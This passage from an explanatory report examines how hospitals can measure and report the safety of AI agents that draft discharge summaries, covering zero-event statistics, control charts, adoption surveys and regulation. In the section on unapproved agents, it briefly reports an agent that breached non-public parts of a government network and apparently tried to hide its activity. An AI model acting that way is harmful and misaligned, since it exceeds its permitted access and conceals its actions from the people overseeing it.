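Harm can also take time to appear. In the earlier hypothetical case, a patient who went home without a blood thinner had a stroke three weeks later. If the hospital counts events on day 30, only patients from the first nine days have had three weeks for such harm to appear. Counting only those patients leaves about 600 runs and a bound of 0.5%. To include the rest, the hospital could wait another three weeks before it counts.

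The early cases may be unusually easy. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in beds without them. After six months, none of the first 100 has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk of cardiac arrest at 3%, but only for patients whom doctors had already judged to be low-risk. Similarly, if 5% of the agent's summaries were for patients on blood thinners, the hospital has only 100 summaries without a reported event for the patients it should worry about most.

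Staff are also likely to be unusually vigilant at launch. They may report more events, which raises the capture rate, but they also correct more drafts before anyone is harmed. If they later catch 80% of errors instead of 95%, as in the earlier example of nurses' notes, an agent that harmed patients in 0.15% of runs will harm them in 0.6%, even though the software has not changed.

If the software changes, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version that was running. Under that rule, if a vendor updated the model halfway through the month, only the 1,000 runs after the update would count.

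Srivastava (2026) proposes a more flexible rule in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. Each piece of evidence would carry an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. A new prompt for medication lists would invalidate the evidence about missing drugs, but not the evidence that a permission lock restricts the agent to one patient's chart. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, and replacing the underlying LLM would probably still invalidate most of the evidence.

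| Circumstance | Runs that count | Upper bound with full capture |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, prompt harm, one version | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Model updated halfway through the month | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Five related runs for each of 400 patients | About 667 | 0.45% |
| Harm that takes three weeks to appear | About 600 | 0.5% |
| Patients on blood thinners only | 100 | 3% |

Dividing a small number of events among many groups creates a similar problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI models respond when their tools occasionally fail. At the three lowest failure rates, none of the 90 groups of trials contained a failure. The groups were too small, since at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing none. On a graph, it would look as if the effect had really disappeared. A hospital dashboard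 that splits a month's 2,000 runs among 20 wards could mislead in the same way. A ward with an event rate of 1 in 100 would still have no events in 37% of months.

### Zero compared with what?

An upper bound of 1 in 670 doesn't show whether the agent is safer than physicians writing the summaries themselves. The hospital also needs to know how often the same kind of event happened before launch. It should count every adverse event that involved a faulty summary, whoever drafted it, because if it counts only events that staff attribute to AI, the number before launch is zero by definition.

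Suppose physicians wrote 2,000 summaries in the month before launch, and two led to adverse events, compared with none for the agent. This is very weak evidence that the agent is safer. If the agent and the physicians were equally safe, each of the two events would be equally likely to fall in either group, and both would fall in the physicians' group about a quarter of the time. Fisher's exact test, which makes this calculation, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.25.

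The rates are just as uncertain. A 95% interval for the physicians' rate runs from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 280, while the agent's rate could be anything up to 1 in 670. The agent might be much safer than the physicians or several times more dangerous. With no events in the agent's group, the physicians' group would need five for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If physicians cause one event in 1,000 summaries, the hospital would need about 5,000 summaries in each group to expect five events in the physicians' group, or 50,000 if staff report only 10% of events.

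A baseline can also show that a count of zero is implausibly low. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to put an upper limit of 2.4 per 1,000 on the rate of liver events if none occurred. But they expected some liver events in these patients regardless of the drug's effect, so they added a comparison group.

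Finding no events in such a study would have been a reason to check how the researchers were looking for them, and the same applies to the agent. If faulty summaries previously harmed 1% of patients, the hospital should expect about 20 adverse events in 2,000 runs of an agent that performs no better or worse. If staff reported every event, receiving no reports would be practically impossible unless the agent had greatly reduced harm. If they reported only 10% of events, there would be a 14% chance of receiving no reports even without any improvement. The hospital should therefore check what share of events staff report before concluding that the agent has reduced harm.

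### The case for taking a clean record seriously

A month with no reported events is still good evidence against frequent failures, even if staff report only a small share of them. If the agent harmed one patient in 20, the hospital would expect 100 adverse events in 2,000 runs. If staff reported 10% of those, it would expect 10 reports, and the chance of receiving none would be less than 1 in 20,000. A badly configured agent might well fail that often, so the first month is a real test.

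The rule of three ignores what the hospital knew about the agent before launch, but a Bayesian calculation can include it. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible event rate seemed before the live runs, and updates it with the new data. The beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient family of priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that such a prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* exposures. After *n* event-free runs with full capture, the updated distribution is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

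The choice of prior makes a large difference. For 2,000 runs without a report, the rate that the agent has a 95% chance of being below would be:

| Prior | Full capture | 10% capture |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Another common "neutral" prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Equivalent to 1 event in 1,000 earlier runs, Beta(1, 999) | 0.10% | 0.25% |
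| Equivalent to 5 events in 1,000 earlier runs, Beta(5, 995) | 0.30% | 0.76% |

The first two priors are both meant to add no information, but one gives a bound about 50% higher than the other. With full capture, the last prior gives a higher bound than the rule of three, because one month without events doesn't outweigh the five events in testing. A hospital that uses test results to justify a lower bound has to include them even when they raise it.

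Prior evidence matters most when capture is poor. At a capture rate of 10%, 2,000 live runs carry about as much information as 200 runs in which someone would have caught every event, so 1,000 earlier runs dominate the result. Similarly, in Huso and colleagues' work on wind turbines, the prior clearly affected the upper bound when searchers had less than about a 15% chance of finding a carcass, and hardly mattered above about 45%. This favors a careful silent trial, because reviewers look for every error. But silent-mode runs count in full only if live use resembles the trial, and errors in a silent trial are not yet adverse events.

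Some priors contain assumptions that are hard to see. Winkler and colleagues use Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before some scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and none of the first 167 patients given the new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate. Winkler and colleagues used a prior with an average rate equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%, and got an upper bound of only 0.11%.

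The beta distribution behind this seemingly remarkable improvement was fitted to two reasonable assumptions, but it also implies roughly even odds that the new substance harms fewer than one patient in 500 million. Few doctors would believe that, because the previous substance harmed one in 670.

Zhao and colleagues warn about this problem in their work on self-driving cars. An assessor who has to supply a complete prior may add assumptions that nobody can justify, and when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". The method then finds the least favourable result among all priors that fit this statement.

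For a clean record, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. Either the agent just meets its target, or its rate is just above the limit that the hospital wants to rule out. If θ is the earlier confidence, t the target rate and p the limit, the hospital's confidence that the rate is at or below the limit is at least:

θ(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the hospital is initially 80% confident that the agent meets a target of 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. If monitoring captures every event, 2,000 runs with no reported events raise that confidence to 96%. If the hospital had started at 50%, its confidence would rise to 86%. If monitoring captures only 10% of events, confidence rises from 80% to only 83%, or from 50% to about 54%, so the month of live use adds almost nothing to what the hospital already believed.

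So the debate about a clean record is largely about what justifies the earlier confidence. A thousand clean tests can't support a rate of 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues instead base that confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A hospital's equivalent is the permission lock that keeps an agent in one patient's chart, which could justify high confidence that the agent won't open another one. Nothing comparable prevents an LLM from omitting a drug, so a clean record supports a much stronger claim that the agent won't open the wrong chart than that it won't omit a drug.

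An upper bound is also the wrong number for some decisions. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder. The chance was 1.8% if the false-positive rate equalled the rule of three's upper bound, and 5.3% with the average rate that the researchers thought most reasonable. The seemingly cautious bound therefore understated the chance that she had the disorder. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it compared an agent's upper bound with physicians' average rate, because almost any new agent would look worse.

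Predicting future runs can be more useful than putting an upper bound on the event rate. If every event rate was equally likely beforehand and every event is reported, 2,000 runs without an event imply only about an even chance that the next 2,000 will also have none. Managers who expect the record to continue may therefore overreact to a first event that should not surprise them.

### Charts for rare events

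A hospital that counts events also needs to know when their rate has changed. The control chart in the previous section works well for edits to drafts, which happen every week. Rare events don't occur in most weeks, so a chart of their weekly rate is mostly a line at zero.

A g-chart plots the number of cases between events instead. If x̄ is the average gap, the usual limits, which *SPC Charts for Rare Events* sets out, are:

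limits = x̄ ± 3 × √(x̄ × (x̄ + 1))

The chapter applies the chart to 2,193 births. In 16 of them, the baby showed signs of a lack of oxygen. The chart would signal an improvement only after at least 518 births in a row without such a case.

For a discharge agent that causes an adverse event once in 1,000 runs on average, the upper limit on a g-chart is about 4,000 runs between events. Two consecutive months without an event would just about reach it. But the lower limit is below zero, so no gap can cross it, even if the agent harms patients in two consecutive runs. With these limits, the chart can therefore show that an agent has become safer but not that it has become more dangerous. It also gains a point only when an event is reported, so a hospital with no reports has an empty chart.

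A hospital can fill part of this gap by checking how soon a second event follows the first. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a second event will follow within 50 runs only about 5% of the time. Two events that close together are good reason to suspect that the rate has risen, especially if they share a cause.

For detecting deterioration, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* that the CUSUM chart was the fastest of four types. This chart keeps a running score that rises after each event and falls slightly after each clean case, but never below zero. For each case, the score changes by:

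- log(R) − log(1 + p × (R − 1)) after an event
- −log(1 + p × (R − 1)) after a clean case

Here p is the normal event rate, and R is the odds ratio the chart should detect, such as 2 for a doubling of the odds. With p at 1 in 1,000 and R at 2, a run with an event adds 0.69 to the score and a run without one subtracts 0.001. If the alarm is set at 3.5, a common choice, it takes six events fairly close together to trigger it. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long record without events doesn't delay the alarm if events become more frequent later.

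With a normal rate of 1%, the CUSUM chart in Neuburger and colleagues' comparison needed an average of 750 patients to detect a doubling of the rate, while an ordinary control chart needed 1,000. With a normal rate of 1 in 1,000, the CUSUM chart would need roughly 7,500 runs, or nearly four months at 2,000 runs a month, and by then the agent would have caused about 15 adverse events. If staff reported only 10% of adverse events, the chart would take about three years to detect the doubling, and the agent would have caused about 150.

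A lower alarm threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. The hospital should investigate every case of severe harm without waiting for a CUSUM chart to signal. These charts work better for more common problems that lead to harm, such as missing medication changes that auditors find in a regular sample.

The log should also record what kind of failure each event was. A self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking in an emergency, but some logs record only that it failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors tried to use them cautiously. Hippocratic AI's single figure for Polaris's escalation errors has the same weakness, since it does not separate the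 kinds of error.

### How to report zero

When a treatment is said to have caused no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A hospital that announces zero reported events can answer these questions in the announcement, and should also state what it counted as an event and which version of the software was running.

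Clinical researchers already report an upper bound when they observe zero events. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* gives the 3/n bound for each complication that no patient had, and notes that these bounds do not establish a true rate of zero. It mislabels them as two-sided limits, which would be about a quarter higher. The bounds are valid only if the researchers noticed every complication, so a hospital that relies on voluntary reports should also state what share of events those reports capture.

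For the 2,000 runs, assuming one for each patient and three more weeks of follow-up, a hospital could write:

Version 3.2 of the agent drafted discharge summaries for 2,000 patients from 1 to 30 September 2026. By 21 October, staff had filed no voluntary reports of adverse events (care that harmed a patient) involving these summaries. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such events is 0.15% of summaries if staff report every event, and about 1.5% if they report one in ten.

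## Surveys of hospital practice and the rules hospitals work under

A hospital can publish a statement like that only if it knows which version of the agent ran, how often, and who was looking for harm. The best published surveys give only some idea of how many American hospitals could do so, because they don't count agents separately. Their figures on use cover generative AI of every kind, and their figures on testing and monitoring cover older predictive software.

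### How many hospitals use agents

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, which had a 55% response rate. The researchers work for the federal health IT office and two universities, and they weighted the answers to represent all non-federal acute care hospitals. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. Several of the uses are ones that agents can take on:

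| Use of generative AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded visits | 73% |
| Writing messages for the patient portal | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handoffs | 33% |
| Running a chatbot for patients | 32% |
| Summarising charts when patients arrive from another care setting | 26% |

Hospitals reported what their tools did but not how they worked, so a hospital with an agent like MedAgentBrief and one whose software drafts a summary in a single pass would both tick the box for discharge summaries. Based on these answers, at most about a third of hospitals had an agent for discharge summaries, and the true share could be far lower. The survey closed in October 2025, so use has probably grown since.

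US hospitals' use of language models built into the EHR nearly doubled in a year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put it at 31.5% in 2024, and the 2025 figure on the same basis is 61%. Richwine and colleagues write that use of generative AI more than doubled, but they compare the 2024 figure with a 2025 figure that uses a different definition.

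Of the hospitals that generated discharge summaries, 67% relied only on their record supplier's software. A faulty update from one large supplier could introduce the same omission at many hospitals in the same week. Of the hospitals with a patient chatbot, 83% got it only from sources other than their record supplier, so a fault in one chatbot may be harder to recognise at other hospitals.

The available figures on agents themselves come from vendors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. The survey found that 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The 28% is at best a rough indication of how many hospitals have agents in production, because Bettelheim gives no response rate, the sample wasn't limited to hospitals,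 and Imprivata benefits if hospitals worry about agents.

### How many test and monitor their software

The 2024 hospital survey had a response rate of 51.5%, and 2,174 hospitals answered its questions on AI. Those that used predictive AI also said how much of it they had evaluated on their own patients' data. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, covered the same survey, and Healthcare Dive reported its figures for hospitals that did any evaluation. Everson and colleagues give the share that evaluated most or all of their models:

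| What the hospital did | For any models | For most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Checked for bias | 74% | 53% |
| Monitored or evaluated after go-live | 79% | 53% |

About a quarter of these hospitals therefore monitored some, but not most, of their predictive software. A third did none of the three things for most of their models. The answers came from the person at each hospital who knew its technology best, and nobody checked them. "Monitored" could mean a monthly audit by clinicians or an occasional look at a dashboard.

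Monitoring may well be worse for agents than for predictive models. Software can automatically check a readmission score against whether the patient came back. An agent's discharge summary has no such outcome to check against, so a clinician has to compare it with the chart.

Hospitals that tested more did not always adopt generative AI sooner. Of the hospitals that did all three things for most of their models, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of the hospitals that did only one, 61% already used it. Everson and colleagues conclude that some hospitals adopt these tools without complete safeguards. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI in this year's survey, so later figures may show whether those hospitals have added the missing safeguards.

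### Twelve studies that reported no continuing oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

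That conclusion doesn't follow from the finding. As Yesil describes it, the review counted what the studies reported, and a paper about building and launching a tool may be published before monitoring starts or may leave monitoring out for lack of space. The hospitals may have had oversight that the studies didn't report, and someone would have to ask them to find out. Yesil also doesn't name the review or list its studies, which makes the claim hard to check.

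Even if none of the 12 deployments had oversight, that would be weak evidence about hospitals in general. By the calculation behind the rule of three, as many as 22% of similar deployments could still have a formal oversight mechanism. That assumes the 12 were a random sample, which published studies rarely are. At least two health systems have such a mechanism. Stanford checks samples of ChatEHR's conversations, and Duke sends flagged incident reports to an AI reviewer.

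*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* provides more direct evidence of what can be missing, though only from two AI deployments at one English hospital trust. The researchers retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to both. At launch, the records for data protection and procurement were more complete than those for staff readiness, local validation, and rules for monitoring and stopping the software. Staff also lacked a clear way to report disagreement with the software. The researchers did not test whether different assessors would score the deployments alike, so the ranking of gaps is tentative.

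### Tools that vendors call agentic

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, including developers, researchers, executives and clinicians, held between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current tools need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher in clinical AI called the tools "0% autonomous". The interviewees attributed the need for oversight to the risk of errors, legal liability and the limits of the technology.

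They also disagreed about what an agent is. Developers tended to mean software that plans, divides up a task and uses tools, while people closer to patient care more often meant a workflow with fixed steps. Some would not call most current products agents, because each does only one job. This makes Imprivata's 28% even harder to interpret, since two officials with the same software could answer differently.

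Some limits on agents come from the work itself and have little to do with caution. One interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and a lot of forms. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves much of the work undone.

The study is good evidence of how people in the field think, but weaker evidence of what hospitals do, because many participants were researchers or students and some were recruited through referrals. Its conclusion that fully autonomous systems don't exist in clinical settings fits diagnosis and treatment, but voice agents already talk to patients without anyone approving each sentence. The paper also describes autonomy as decreasing in deployment, which a single round of interviews can't show.

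A hospital can avoid much of the confusion by classifying each task instead of each product. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale from A0, where software only provides information, to A4, where it manages care and adapts. At A2, a person authorises each action in advance, while at A3 the agent acts within set limits without that approval. A voice agent could be at A3 for moving an appointment and at A2 for a refill that a nurse must approve. Liu and Liu acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether different people would classify the same task the same way.

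### Agents that nobody approved

In Imprivata's survey, 72% of the officials said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. This figure does not measure the share of tools that lacked approval, but even a few unapproved agents can undermine monitoring, because a monitoring plan covers only the software the hospital knows about.

Suppose a physician pastes a patient's notes into a personal AI agent and copies the resulting discharge summary into the record. The hospital has no trace or version number for the agent, and nobody will include the summary in an audit of AI output. If the summary omits a blood thinner, a reviewer will take the omission for an ordinary mistake by the physician. The hospital's baseline for physicians working alone will also include some AI-written summaries, so comparing an approved agent with that baseline would partly compare it with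 other AI.

Privacy is a more immediate problem. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a written contract with any company that handles patient information on its behalf, and it is unlikely to have one for an agent that a physician signed up for alone.

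Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. The inventory will miss any tool that nobody registers, so a hospital should compare it with network logs and software purchases. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving agents credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. These credentials restrict the agents a hospital has approved, but an agent that runs under a physician's own login may be able to open whatever the physician can.

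Agents can also come from outside the hospital. Bettelheim reports, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending breached non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide its activity. No hospital inventory would list such an agent, so the hospital has to rely on its ordinary defences against intruders.

### Rules in the United States

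Rules on AI in hospitals differ widely in force. This is how the main ones apply in December 2026 to an agent that drafts discharge summaries for a physician to edit and sign:

| Rule | Binding? | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | No | Nothing, though the guidance recommends monitoring the agent and logging its errors |
| US device law | Yes, for devices | Usually nothing, because the agent is probably exempt |
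| US device incident reporting | Yes, for devices | Nothing if the agent is exempt; otherwise report deaths and serious injuries |
| Medicare's conditions for hospitals | Yes, for hospitals that take part | Have the responsible clinician authenticate the summary; track and analyse adverse events |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but some duties start later | Make sure staff understand the agent; prepare for further duties if it is a medical device |
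| England's clinical safety standard DCB0160 | Yes, for NHS organisations | Appoint a clinical safety officer, log hazards and write a safety case |

US rules are split among several agencies. Joyce and colleagues list the FDA, the health department's civil rights office and the federal health IT office, and note that states are adding laws. The guidance that deals most directly with AI is voluntary. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant. Its standards include monitoring and validating safety performance, but hospitals don't have to seek certification.

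Device law is binding, but much of the software in this field falls outside it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for hospital administration is generally not a medical device. The same goes for software that gives a clinician advice, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently check the basis for the advice. An agent that summarises existing notes for a physician would normally be exempt, but it could become a device if it began to recommend drug doses without showing its reasons. The exemption for advice covers only advice to professionals, so an agent that assesses patients' symptoms by phone could also be a device. The FDA's guidance on which software counts as a device, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law but isn't binding.

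Regulating an agent as a medical device would give a hospital less assurance than it might expect. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, cautions regulators and buyers that market authorisation is not enough to show that a tool is safe in a particular setting. Whether or not the agent is regulated as a device, a hospital would need to test it on the hospital's own records.

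Device status matters more after an injury. If information reasonably suggests that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. It doesn't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. None of these duties apply to an exempt agent.

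Even when an agent is exempt, Medicare's conditions require the hospital to track adverse events, analyse their causes and take preventive action. They also require the responsible clinician to authenticate entries in the record, so that clinician has to sign the summary. The signature identifies who is responsible for the summary but doesn't show how carefully they read it.

State law can give hospitals a reason to have clinicians review what an agent writes. Since January 2025, California has required messages to patients about their clinical information to include a notice and directions for reaching a person if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. A California hospital that let an agent send discharge instructions directly to patients would have to include both, unless a physician reviewed the text first.

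### Rules in the European Union and England

The EU AI Act applies in stages. Under the version adopted in 2024, the main duties start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties for devices are still in the future on either timetable, but a hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients should confirm which date applies.

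Whether a summary agent is high-risk depends mainly on EU medical device law. Software that only stores or retrieves notes is usually not a medical device. An agent may be one if its supplier intends doctors to base treatment decisions on its output, and it will then usually need outside approval. Once the high-risk duties apply, a hospital using a high-risk agent would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

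Since February 2025, the Act has required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, though the Commission's proposal would soften this duty. For a summary agent, that could mean teaching physicians that drafts omit information more often than they contain invented information. Suppliers must also design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This affects voice agents but not agents that only draft summaries.

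England's rules are the most specific about safety work before go-live. Two health IT standards are mandatory in the NHS: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The hospital keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. For a summary agent, the log might include an omitted blood thinner, the checks that should catch the omission, and the chance that those checks fail. The hospital must revisit this work when the software changes.

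These duties apply whether or not the software is a medical device. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device. The same summary agent could therefore be exempt in the United States and regulated in England.

### Deploying widely or holding some uses back

The strongest case for deploying widely under human review is that physicians already leave things out of the summaries they write at the end of long shifts. An AI draft gives them something to correct, they remain responsible for the result, and the hospital can switch the tool off. Waiting for perfect evidence would prolong the current workload and its errors. Nebraska Medicine follows much the same reasoning with its back-office tools.

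Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes an industry survey in which 68% of health systems had adopted AI for clinical notes. More than half of those that could quantify a return said they had at least doubled their money. That figure excludes systems that couldn't measure a return, and financial returns are not evidence of patient safety.

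Other leaders rule out particular uses of AI. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that they include the technology chiefs of Mass General Brigham and Reid Health. The interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues contain the best arguments for this position. A startup's chief executive, who would gain from looser limits, warned that letting AI write patients' histories straight into the permanent record would eventually lead to terrible mistakes because there are so many records. A professor who is also a chief data scientist had asked a multi-agent system which trials a patient was eligible for, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. He added that an error rate tolerable in primary care, where a doctor can correct course at the next visit, may be unacceptable in an emergency room.

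Many hospital leaders seem to share this caution. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* describes a November 2025 survey in which they rated unsupervised AI as risky in high-stakes care and preferred tools that support clinicians. Reaction Data, a research firm, ran the survey, and Carta Healthcare, which sells AI-assisted data services to hospitals, released it. Liu and Liu similarly argue that greater autonomy is optional and that some tasks may never need more than advice or actions that a human confirms.

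The two positions are closer than they seem. Mass General Brigham built irAE-Agent while ruling out other uses, and Nebraska Medicine shelved a tool that wasn't accurate enough. Both sides want a person to check important work, but they disagree on how much that check achieves once an agent produces thousands of drafts.

Supporters of wide use can cite the stroke study, in which physicians made better decisions with AI advice than without it, while more cautious readers can cite the simulations in which most physicians missed an error in a drafted message. Neither source shows what share of serious errors clinicians catch in routine work, or whether that share falls over time. A hospital could measure both by rechecking a random sample of signed summaries at launch and again six months later. It would have a good reason to expand use if the clinicians who signed the summaries had caught nearly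 all the serious errors both times.
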